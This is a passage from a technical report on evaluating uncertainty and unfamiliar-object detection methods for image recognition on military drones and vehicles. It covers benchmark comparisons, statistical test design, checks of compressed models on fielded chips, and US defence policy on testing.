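| ReAct with energy, one pass | 0.886 | 0.925 | 54% | 30% |
| Deep ensemble, five passes | 0.911 | 0.946 | 40% | 19% |
| Perturb-and-Correct, repeated passes | 0.916 | 0.951 | 33% | 18% |

The error rate is the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". Under the OpenOOD definition explained earlier, the ensemble misses 40 percent of near unfamiliar images. In studies that count unfamiliar images as the positives, the same figure would mean that the ensemble has to flag 40 percent of familiar images to catch 95 percent of near unfamiliar ones. The methods rank in the same order under both definitions, but an evaluator who writes the figure into a requirement needs to know which definition the developer used.

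The ensemble also did better on far images, which does not fit the pattern Liu and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that Quint applied Mahalanobis distance to an ordinary network, whereas SNGP changes how the network trains. Quint's result shows what a developer loses by adding a low-compute score to a finished model, but it is weak evidence about a model trained to be distance-aware.

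Quint's own method, Perturb-and-Correct, builds an ensemble from one trained network. It randomly alters the weights of one layer, then refits the next layer so that the outputs on a set of familiar images barely change. Repeating this produces many versions whose outputs nearly match on familiar images but can differ on others. Building them took at most about 100 seconds, compared with 8,010 seconds to train each member of an ordinary ensemble. The method saves much less time onboard. With the same number of members, the two methods took 7.53 and 7.26 milliseconds per image, although versions that differ only in a late layer could share the computation before it.

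The approach can also fail because an unusual input does not always make the members disagree. Quint tested it on simulated robots, where the task was to predict how a body would move and the far inputs came from random actions. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for three of the bodies but 0.343 for a humanoid, which is much worse than guessing.

The ranking changed on a larger problem. With a vision transformer of 87 million parameters trained on ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance, which needs one pass, scored 0.788 on near images and 0.926 on far ones. Perturb-and-Correct, which needs 20 passes for its 20 members, scored 0.765 and 0.879, and plain softmax scored 0.735 and 0.860. Quint's results for this network do not include a deep ensemble, and few small platforms could run a network of that size at video rate. The result therefore mainly shows that a ranking from one network may not hold for another.

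Ray's comparison of scores, described earlier, also included a five-member ensemble, whose AUROC averaged 0.883 over house numbers, CIFAR-100 classes and noise. With a single network each, energy averaged 0.880 and the nearest-neighbour score 0.897. The nearest-neighbour score's lead may come entirely from the noise images, on which it reached 0.991, and pure noise is an unlikely target. Ray's own pipeline averaged 0.948, but the advantages described earlier make its comparison with the ensemble unfair.

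*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) tested near detection with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ten dropout passes scored 0.842, the paper's own single-pass method scored 0.802, and another single-pass network, which arranges its features in a curved (hyperbolic) space, scored 0.861. The networks were at most about 88 percent accurate, compared with about 96 percent in the tests by Liu and colleagues, and the study used only three training runs. The results are therefore weak evidence that dropout can help on near images and that some single-pass designs may not need it.

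Results from other fields are mixed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026), SNGP detected unfamiliar images substantially better than dropout or a plain network, with similar accuracy on familiar ones. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), which used brain signals recorded while people imagined moving, dropout beat every other method. DDU and DUQ came last, behind plain softmax, and a deep ensemble did not differ significantly from softmax. This disagreement is a reason to distrust rankings from photographs when evaluating a sensor other than an ordinary camera.

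The widest recent comparison, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), covers fourteen methods, including dropout, deep ensembles, SNGP, DDU and evidential networks. It ranks them separately on near and far images. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 on CIFAR-10, where 1 would mean the same order, and 0.74 on photographs of faces. A method that does well on far images therefore usually does well on near ones too, which suggests that a method with poor far results is unlikely to do well on near images. The swap between SNGP and the ensemble is consistent with this, since two close competitors can change places without much effect on the correlation across fourteen methods.

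### Whether one larger network would do as well

A deep ensemble of five networks has five times the weights and arithmetic of one, so part of its advantage over a single network may come from size alone. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe and colleagues (2022) argued that it does. They found that a single larger network with similar accuracy could reproduce the benefits usually credited to ensembles, including better uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. In their view, disagreement between members adds little that a more accurate network would not provide.

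In tests by Xia and Bouganis, using a larger network did not reliably improve detection of unfamiliar images, but adding a second network did. This conflicts with the findings of Abe and colleagues, perhaps partly because Abe and colleagues compare models of similar accuracy, while Xia and Bouganis compare models by the arithmetic they need, which is the limiting resource onboard.

Accuracy and detection tend to rise together. In Quint's tests the ensemble was 96.6 percent accurate and the single networks about 95.7 percent. Liu and colleagues saw a similar gain on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on CIFAR-100, from 80.4 to 82.5 percent. But the AugMix network matched the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and was better at detecting both kinds of unfamiliar image, so some of the ensemble's advantage in detection may come from its higher accuracy. How much is still disputed. The answer matters less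 to an evaluator, because the useful comparison is among the options that fit the budget: five small networks, one network five times the size, or one small network with better training.

### Degraded images of familiar objects

Smoke, rain, blur and sensor noise pose a different problem because they can make the network wrong about familiar objects. A good uncertainty score should be higher when the network is wrong. The AUROC for this task is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.

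Catching errors and finding unfamiliar objects can require opposite uncertainty scores for the same image. If the network mislabels a truck in fog as a carrier, a high score correctly flags the error, but it is a false alarm for finding unfamiliar objects because the truck was in the training data. If the network labels the truck correctly, a high score is wrong for both tasks. The network has no correct label for a harvester, so results for mislabeled trucks do not show whether it would flag the harvester.

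Postels and colleagues tested dropout and ensembles, among other methods, on corrupted CIFAR images, simulated driving scenes and corrupted photographs of city streets. They used 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. In the street and driving scenes the network labelled every pixel, so the scores for those scenes are calculated over pixels.

| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street scenes | Driving, changing light and rain |
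|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Plain softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

On corrupted CIFAR images, methods that use repeated passes had a clear advantage. SNGP, the best of the distance-aware methods, recovered 75 percent of the ensemble's lead over softmax on CIFAR-10, but only about 42 percent on CIFAR-100. DDU did far worse than softmax in every column.

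The last column is the closest to what a vehicle or drone would meet, and the advantage nearly vanished there. The ensemble led softmax by 0.009, and dropout did worse than softmax. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperforms softmax, but the two were level on these scenes. If a platform mainly struggles with dusk and rain, a developer could reasonably question whether the extra passes are worthwhile. However, the scenes were simulated, and real thermal and radar sensors degrade differently.

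Postels and colleagues also found that the single-pass methods were competitive at detecting unfamiliar images, even though many were poor at catching errors. They suggest that features hold a lot of information unrelated to whether the label is right, and a score built only from features reacts to all of it. SNGP derives its uncertainty from the prediction itself, which may be why it was better at catching errors.

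Repeated passes also confuse poor images with unfamiliar objects, though less badly. Zamyatin and colleagues measured the disagreement between dropout passes for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The average was 0.022 on clean familiar images, 0.088 on familiar images with the strongest corruption and 0.122 on unfamiliar images of house numbers. Heavy corruption thus raised disagreement about two thirds as much as unfamiliar objects did. Many flags raised on the corrupted images would be useful, because the network classified only 58 percent of those images correctly, but they would mislead an operator into thinking the object is unfamiliar when the problem is image quality.

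### Why the purpose of the flag decides the ranking

Paplhám and colleagues tested how far this separation goes. They had about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so they could estimate the best possible prediction for each image. If 30 of 50 people say "cat" and 20 say "dog", the best prediction is 60% cat and 40% dog. Regret is the model's extra error beyond that of the best prediction. Better knowledge could remove this extra error, which is what epistemic uncertainty is supposed to estimate.

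A method's rank at finding images with large regret was only weakly correlated with its rank at detecting unfamiliar images (0.18 for near images and 0.04 for far ones). Repeating the regret test with a different training run gave almost the same ranking, so random variation between runs does not explain the weak correlation.

Part of the reason is mathematical. If an evaluator knew how often each possible image occurs among familiar and among unfamiliar objects, the best score for telling them apart would be

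s(x) = p_unfamiliar(x) / p_familiar(x).

The best score for detecting unfamiliar images, meaning the one that catches the most at any given false-alarm rate, depends on the distribution of the unfamiliar objects but not on labels or errors. The best score for harvesters and boats may therefore differ from the best score for other makes of truck. No method can be best against every kind of unfamiliar object, and results on images of house numbers are weak evidence of how well a method will detect other objects.

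Moore's scheme, described at the start, uses flagged images to decide what to photograph and label next for retraining. Paplhám and colleagues measured how much each method's choice of images improved a retrained model. On CIFAR-10, the ranking of methods by this improvement had a correlation of about 0.35 with their ranking for detection. Across a set of real-world image collections, including plankton and tree species, the median correlation was −0.21. On most of those collections, even choosing the images with the largest true regret did no better than choosing at random. A programme that justifies an uncertainty method by its value for retraining should therefore measure that value directly.

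### False-alarm rates of 1 percent or less

If a camera runs at 30 frames a second with three familiar vehicles in view, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces about one false alarm a second, unless the system combines frames before it alerts anyone.

AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such rates. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines the share of unfamiliar objects that the system catches at each false-alarm rate.

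| AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.902 (SNGP, near) | 57% | 31% | 10% |
| 0.914 (ensemble, near) | 61% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.960 (SNGP, far) | 80% | 56% | 27% |

At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, both methods would miss about two thirds of the near objects, and one would detect about 4 more per 100 than the other. Allowing slightly more false alarms would improve detection more than moving from one pass to ten.

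Real scores may not follow bell curves. Assuming that they do gives a predicted near error rate of 40 percent for Quint's ensemble, which matches the measured rate, but 49 percent for Mahalanobis distance, whose measured rate was 66 percent. Two methods with similar AUROCs can therefore have very different error rates at the threshold the platform will use. SCOD, a single-network score in Quint's comparison that measures how sensitive the output is to changes the training data would allow, had a lower near AUROC than the ensemble (0.897 against 0.911) but a slightly better near error rate (39 percent against 40).

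Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, looked only at thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. They took the area A under the detection curve up to that rate and rescaled it:

score = ½ × [1 + (A − A_min) / (A_max − A_min)],

where A_min is the area for guessing and A_max the area for a perfect detector. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A score of 0.75 means that the detector catches about half of the unfamiliar images, averaged over those thresholds, and 0.52 means that it catches 4 or 5 percent.

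| Familiar; unfamiliar | Softmax | Deep ensemble, 5 passes | Dropout ensemble, 50 passes | Dropout ensemble with new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits; clothing | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10; house numbers | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10; random noise | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| House numbers; CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 200 ImageNet classes; other objects | 0.51 | – | 0.53 | 0.58 |
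| 200 ImageNet classes; random noise | 0.62 | – | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The deep ensemble performed close to chance in every row where it has a score, even on random noise. The dropout ensemble, which combined five networks with ten passes each, did better on the small images but detected only about 6 percent of the unfamiliar objects in the larger ImageNet photographs. Its fifty passes per image would also require too much computation for a small platform.

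The deep-ensemble column warrants caution because the ensemble's five members trained partly on images altered to provoke wrong labels, all the networks trained for only ten rounds, and the score measured only disagreement among the members. An ordinary ensemble with longer training and an entropy score might do better. It is still fairly safe to conclude that a method can have a good AUROC and be useless below 1 percent. Everett and colleagues did not test SNGP or any other distance-aware model, so the study gives no reason to think that a single pass would do better below 1 percent.

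The new training in the last column is designed to make the ensemble's networks disagree more as an image moves away from the training data. It alters each training image slightly in the direction that lowers disagreement, then penalizes the networks unless disagreement rises in proportion to the alteration. This improved detection in most rows but worsened it on house numbers. Label accuracy fell by 5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 7 percent on ImageNet, a large loss for a recognition system.

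Everett and colleagues also altered the unfamiliar test images to make them look familiar, changing each pixel by at most 2 percent of the pixel range. The dropout ensemble's score on house numbers fell from 0.75 to 0.57, while the version with the new training scored 0.84. This attack requires access to the networks and exact control of the pixels, which an opponent in the field would rarely have. But the result shows that low disagreement is weak evidence that an object is familiar when someone has a motive to deceive the sensor.

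### Evidence from defence and aerial sensors

Studies with military or aerial sensors tend to test one family of methods at a time. In the tests by Safaei and colleagues described earlier, which used visible and thermal images of vehicles, plain softmax reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.95 with three of eight vehicle types held out. A method that needs more compute therefore has limited room to improve on softmax, at least for those vehicles. For radar images of ships, Awais and colleagues found neither softmax nor dropout reliable, although they tested only a low-compute form of dropout.

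*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) recognizes targets and types of jamming together from radar range profiles, which record echo strength along the line of sight and give a one-dimensional outline of the target. Its target data had three classes. To reject unknown targets, the study used OpenMax, which models how far familiar examples stray from the centre of their class and needs only one pass through the network. Under combined jamming, the AUROC was 0.905 and the network accepted 99.75 percent of known targets.

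That acceptance rate corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.25 percent. If the scores followed the bell curves assumed above, a detector with an AUROC of 0.905 would catch only about 17 percent of unknown targets at that threshold, though the true figure could be higher or lower. A buyer who sees the acceptance rate and the AUROC should also ask for the detection rate at the same threshold.

*Model-Agnostic Open-Set Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection for Reliable UAV Perception* (Loukovitis et al., 2025) combines spectral normalization with an entropy score computed from a detector's features, for drone cameras that watch for other aircraft. It reports a relative AUROC gain of up to 10 percent over standard YOLO detectors. A 10 percent gain would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. This is evidence that a single-pass method can improve on a detector's ordinary confidence in the air, but the paper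 does not compare the method with an ensemble. The counter-drone framework mentioned at the start uses a deep ensemble instead, for a task in which distant birds look like drones.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) comes closest to the right design. It compares deep ensembles, 20 dropout passes, softmax and Mahalanobis distance on overhead remote-sensing images. Each ensemble member is a complete network, while dropout repeats only the classification head, so the two methods differ greatly in the computing resources they need. The study uses spiking networks, which pass brief pulses between units and suit special low-power chips, so its ranking might not hold for the ordinary detectors that run on a Jetson module.

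No published study appears to compare repeated passes with a distance-aware model on the same military images and on the computer that would be fielded. Sudhakar and colleagues measured an ensemble, dropout and a single network on a Jetson board, but for indoor depth estimation. Qendro and colleagues did the same for motion sensors and speech, and Lamaakal and colleagues for small photographs and speech on microcontrollers. The military studies have the right targets but test fewer methods. A developer who claims that a single pass loses nothing, or that an ensemble is worth the power it uses, is therefore extrapolating from other images, other hardware or both.

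## Choosing a method and testing it on the fielded computer

Because published studies do not cover the right images and the right computer together, an evaluator has to run that comparison for each programme. The cheapest steps come first, so that they remove options before anyone pays to test them:

1. Fix the false-alarm rate and the miss rate that the user can tolerate. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar objects that the system fails to flag.
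2. Rule out any method that breaks the platform's time, memory or power limit in the worst case.
3. Train a full deep ensemble and keep it on a ground computer as the reference.
4. Compare each remaining method with the reference on the same held-out vehicle types and the same degraded images.
5. Repeat the comparison with the final compressed model on the fielded chip, with the chip hot and at reduced power.

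### Fixing the tolerable error rates

Suppose a drone sees 1,000 objects on a mission, 20 of them unfamiliar, and its detector could run at either of two thresholds.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar objects caught | 19 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar objects missed | 1 | 12 |
| Familiar objects falsely flagged | 196 | about 10 |
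| Total flags | 215 | about 18 |

If a person needs 10 seconds to check each flag, checking them all takes 36 minutes at the loose threshold and 3 minutes at the strict one. The loose threshold flags 11 more unfamiliar objects but adds 186 false flags, about 17 for each extra object found. An analyst reviewing images after a flight might accept that, but a vehicle crew under fire probably would not. On a platform that can only withhold the label from a flagged object, the loose threshold would leave a fifth of the familiar vehicles unlabelled.

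The counts also depend on the mixture of objects. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were unfamiliar, the strict threshold would catch 80, miss 120 and produce only 8 false flags. About nine in ten flags would then be correct, compared with fewer than half before, with the same detector. The user should therefore state the requirement as rates, which the evaluator can convert into counts for several plausible missions.

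Current methods cannot achieve some pairs of false-alarm and miss rates. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, keeping both rates at 1 percent requires an AUROC of 0.9995, but good methods reach only about 0.91 on unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training images. A user who demands 1 percent for both would probably have to reject every method or waive the requirement. Fixing the rates before anyone sees results also helps, because a developer could otherwise pick the threshold at which its own method looks best.

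### Ruling out methods that do not fit

In the worst case, the largest number of objects is in view, every other onboard task is running, and the computer is at the lowest power setting the platform will use. A cascade has to meet the limit with all its extra members running.

One of the two candidates Klein adds for small processors is a repulsive last-layer ensemble, which has one shared backbone and several output heads. Training pushes the heads' outputs apart. The ensemble ran faster than every other uncertainty method in the comparison, including dropout and deep ensembles, and a developer can add it to a finished network by fine-tuning. Like last-layer dropout, it cannot recover details that the backbone has discarded.

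The other candidate, the probabilistic forward pass, replaces repeated sampling with a calculation in which each layer passes on a mean and a variance for every value, assuming the values follow bell curves. Klein reports that it was several orders of magnitude faster than unoptimized sampling. It may still be slower than an ordinary pass, and it needs special software for each type of layer.

The table suggests where to start on each class of platform.

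| Platform | Methods to test first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | SNAP-UQ, QUTE | Both have run on microcontrollers, where full ensembles often exceed the memory |
| Expendable munition | Energy, Mahalanobis distance with scaled features, SNGP | One pass suits a cheap module and a short deadline |
| Small drone | SNGP, last-layer ensemble, distilled student | The detector may leave only a few milliseconds per frame |
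| Small drone, if the flag can arrive later than the label | One ensemble member per frame | The delay is acceptable, but the system has to track each object |
| Ground vehicle with several cameras | SNGP on every image, plus a capped number of ensemble checks | The vehicle has more power, but its cameras share the computer |
| Ground station | Full deep ensemble | Power and cooling are rarely the limit |

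Every comparison should include plain softmax, because it requires no computation beyond what produces the label, and a more complex method has to outperform it to be worth using. With some compiled models, softmax may be the only option.

### The reference ensemble and the held-out vehicles

Comparing a substitute with the reference ensemble shows how much detection is lost by using the smaller computer. If the ensemble catches 60 percent of unfamiliar vehicles and the substitute catches 55 percent at the same false-alarm rate, the loss is 5 percentage points. If both catch only 20 percent, computing power is not the main problem, and more varied training images may help more than a faster chip. The evaluator should score both against the vehicles' true identities, because scoring the substitute by its agreement with the ensemble would count their shared mistakes as correct.

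The evaluator needs the developer's training images and network design to build the reference. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational tests of AI-enabled systems, lists both among the items that test organizations should seek through the acquisition contract. It also describes an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the developer's data and stays hidden from the developer.

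The evaluator has to hold out whole vehicle types, such as tractors, because a new photograph of a familiar truck doesn't test how the method handles an unfamiliar type. The evaluator also has to check every stage at which the developer might have used the held-out types. A distilled student may have learned from auxiliary images that include tractors. Lamaakal and colleagues convert their SNAP-UQ score to a value between 0 and 1 with a curve that they fit to labelled examples, some of them corrupted or unfamiliar. If those examples included tractors, a test on tractors would overstate how well the method handles new types. If the backbone was first trained on a large public photograph collection, that collection probably included tractors too.

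The held-out types should include look-alikes as well as obvious outsiders, and results should be reported separately for each type. A detector with an average detection rate of 80 percent could catch every boat and bus but only one ambulance in five.

The evaluator needs both clear and degraded images of familiar vehicles to measure false alarms, and the same mix for unfamiliar vehicles to measure misses. Moore warns that a model is biased towards images taken with the same technology and in the same surroundings as its training data, and lists camera angle and resolution among the things that change between missions. The test images should therefore be taken with the camera the platform will carry, at realistic heights and ranges.

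Each method needs its own threshold, set on familiar images that are not reused in the test. With 200 such images, the threshold for a 1 percent false-alarm rate depends on the two highest scores, so one odd photograph can move it a lot.

Running every method on the same encounters makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the ensemble and a substitute are each tested on the same 200 unfamiliar vehicles. Both catch 100 of them, both miss another 72, the ensemble alone catches 20, and the substitute alone catches 8. The ensemble leads by 6 percentage points, and the evidence for which method is better comes only from the 28 vehicles on which they differ. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 4 percent of the time, so the lead is probably real.

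### How many encounters a test needs

A low miss rate takes a lot of evidence to support. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a miss rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, that chance must be at most 5 percent when p is 0.01:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The evaluator therefore needs 299 encounters with unfamiliar objects and no misses. Allowing one miss raises the number of encounters to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The evaluator has to choose how many misses to allow before the test starts, because extending a test until the result looks good makes it easier for a poor system to pass.

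A good system can still fail the 299-encounter test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing the test without a miss. A larger test that allows a few misses reduces this risk.

Look-alike vehicles will usually need a looser limit on the miss rate, which takes fewer encounters to test. For example, 30 misses in 100 independent encounters support the claim that the miss rate is below 39 percent.

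Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second gives 300 frames, but they do not amount to 300 encounters. They show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle, in the same light and against the same background. If the network mistakes a harvester for a truck in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A standard formula for grouped data shows how little the extra frames add:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

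where ρ is the average correlation between the results for two frames. With 300 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 2. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 1.1.

The evaluator should treat the whole clip as one encounter and define a catch beforehand, for example as a flag that arrives before the deadline. A second flight past the same parked harvester adds much less evidence than a flight past a different harvester in another field on another day.

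The choice of vehicle types also limits the conclusion. If all 299 encounters involve one model of harvester, the evaluator cannot extend the result to tractors. A claim about unfamiliar types in general requires treating each type as one sample. If a detector reliably flags ten types picked at random, the same calculation shows only that it fails on fewer than 26 percent of types. Even that figure may be optimistic, because in practice testers use the vehicles they can borrow or photograph, not a random selection.

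### Repeating the test on the compressed model

Detection results from a network before 8-bit conversion or other compression describe software that will not fly.

The evaluator can start with differential testing, a technique listed in the Department of Defense manual. It compares the outputs of similar programs and treats inconsistencies as signs of a fault. The evaluator runs the same images through the workstation model and the converted model on the fielded chip, then compares the scores image by image. If the labels match but the scores differ, that suggests conversion has changed which images the system flags.

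Even a small drift in scores can matter. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal width, and a developer sets a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar objects and detects 40 percent of unfamiliar ones. The table shows what happens if conversion shifts every score by half a standard deviation and the threshold stays the same.

| Change in every score | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
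|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 40% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 3.4% | 60% |
| Half a standard deviation lower | 0.2% | 23% |

The AUROC is identical in all three rows because the order of the scores has not changed. Comparing only AUROC before and after conversion would not reveal the problem. Choosing a new threshold with the converted model corrects a uniform shift like this one.

Changing the threshold cannot separate familiar from unfamiliar objects if conversion has made their scores nearly the same. The conversion software often sets the range of the 8-bit numbers from a sample of familiar images and clips values outside it. If a feature runs from 0 to 10 on trucks and reaches 14 on a harvester, the converted network records 10 for the harvester. Clipping removes the value that distinguished the harvester but does not affect accuracy on trucks. The evaluator should ask which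 images the developer used to set the range, and should compare the share of values clipped on familiar and unfamiliar vehicles.

Automatic compression tools could make this worse. Klein's Galen uses speed measurements from the target processor to choose how strongly to compress each layer, and is designed to preserve accuracy. As long as accuracy holds, such a tool can heavily compress a layer even when the uncertainty score depends on small differences in that layer's output. A developer could add the detection rate at the required false-alarm rate to the tool's targets.

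Conversion may affect some scores less than others. Lamaakal and colleagues designed SNAP-UQ so that rescaling individual channels leaves its score unchanged, which makes the score less dependent on how the conversion software scales the numbers. Rounding and clipping can still affect it.

### Heat, reduced power and dropped frames

A digital chip that slows down in the heat normally produces the same scores, but later. Suppose the detector and the uncertainty check together take 32 milliseconds on a cool chip, just under the 33.3 milliseconds available at 30 frames a second. If heat cuts the chip's speed by 20 percent, they take 40 milliseconds, and the system can process only 25 of every 30 frames.

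Losing five frames a second may do little harm if the remaining frames show the same vehicles. It is more dangerous if the software skips the uncertainty check to keep labels on time, because the labels then arrive without scores. If the software treats a missing score as low uncertainty, every unfamiliar object passes as familiar when the chip is most heavily loaded. The evaluator can test for this by switching off the uncertainty check in the flight software and observing what happens to the labels. A safe design withholds any label that has no score.

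Flags that arrive late should count as misses. If a model catches 60 percent of unfamiliar objects on a workstation and 15 percent of its scores miss the deadline on a hot chip, the detection rate falls to 51 percent, assuming that delays are unrelated to the objects. The actual rate may be lower, because scenes with many objects take longer to process and may also contain more unfamiliar ones.

To measure this, the evaluator can play recorded video through the fielded board in its sealed case, with navigation and every other task running. The test should continue for at least the length of a mission, so that heat has time to build up. For every frame, the log needs:

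- the time at which the image arrived
- the label and the uncertainty score, with the time of each
- the chip's temperature, clock speed and power draw
- any frame or uncertainty check that the software skipped

Writing the log also takes time and power, so a short run without it would show whether the log itself causes delays.

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Four temperatures, three power settings, three levels of computing load and a link that is either working or lost make 72 combinations. Combinatorial testing, which the manual also lists, examines how such conditions interact. It is common to test only every pair of conditions, which takes as few as 12 runs here. These runs would find a fault that appears only when the chip is both hot and on low power, but could miss one that needs three conditions at once.

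Heat can change the scores themselves on an analog chip, because the chip's noise varies with temperature. The noise also varies from chip to chip. Of the protections that Klein and colleagues compared, training with added noise worked best, but only when the noise in training matched the noise in use. An evaluator would need to test several analog chips and repeat the detection test at each temperature. Image sensors also tend to be noisier when hot, so at least part of the test should use a live camera at the same temperature as the board.

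### Flags when the link is lost

If the system refers flags to a person, the evaluator should cut the link at three points: before the system sees an object, after it raises a flag but before anyone replies, and during the reply. Each time, the evaluator should check whether the platform withholds the label or goes on to use it.

Restoring the link can also create a backlog, because all the stored flags arrive at once. The 215 flags in the earlier example would take 36 minutes to review, and some would concern objects the platform left behind long ago. The system therefore needs a rule for which flags expire and which remain useful for retraining.

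The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) includes in its definition of failure any loss of function caused by degraded communications, jamming, decoys or unanticipated battlefield situations. Under the directive, if a system cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Without a communications link, it can only end the engagement. The directive does not state that an unfamiliar object triggers this rule, so a programme has to specify that in its own requirements.

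### What official rules require

No public US rule examined here expressly requires a programme to measure uncertainty on the computer it will field. Directive 3000.09 comes closest. It requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, realistic developmental and operational tests, and tests of later changes. Before officials approve fielding of certain autonomous weapons, they must confirm that someone will monitor changes in the operating environment and in the data the system receives. An uncertainty score could support that monitoring, but the directive does not mention one and sets no numerical error rate. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a reconnaissance drone that carries the same recognition model as an armed one.

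The directive may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and called for a review every year. As of early December, no new version appears to be public, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also dates the last update to January 2023.

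Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a quick rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive could weaken testing. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that compresses test and evaluation or limits human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether a revision weakens testing. A bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

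The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days (by 3 October). Officials would review the methods before any publication. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Methods based on that definition could include tests with unfamiliar objects, though the memorandum does not mention uncertainty scores.

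Manual 5000.101 is more specific than the directive. It covers AI-enabled systems whether or not they carry weapons, and it requires the independent test dataset to contain out-of-distribution samples. But their stated purpose is to show robustness to changing conditions, which a network can do by correctly labelling a truck in snow. The manual does not require the network to flag a harvester as unfamiliar. It names accuracy, precision and recall as performance measures and leaves programmes to add others.

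The manual also requires evaluators to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for different platforms, but it lets them install the trained model in a planned simulation environment, on the planned operational hardware or in another operational environment. A programme could therefore examine compression without measuring flags on the fielded board, especially if it checks only accuracy.

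The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and, for autonomous systems, its *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) cover developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks help them do it. Advice in a guidebook would therefore not normally bind a supplier unless the contract adopted it.

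NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, include testing and assurance throughout a system's life. They are general and don't specify which uncertainty measure to use or which computer to test on. Allied buyers also have national rules to check, such as the British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 on dependable AI.

Until a rule requires the measurement, a buyer who wants it must require it in the contract. The contract can state the two error rates, the deadline for a flag, the number of independent encounters, and the temperature and power setting for the test. It can also let the evaluator choose the held-out vehicles without telling the supplier what they are.
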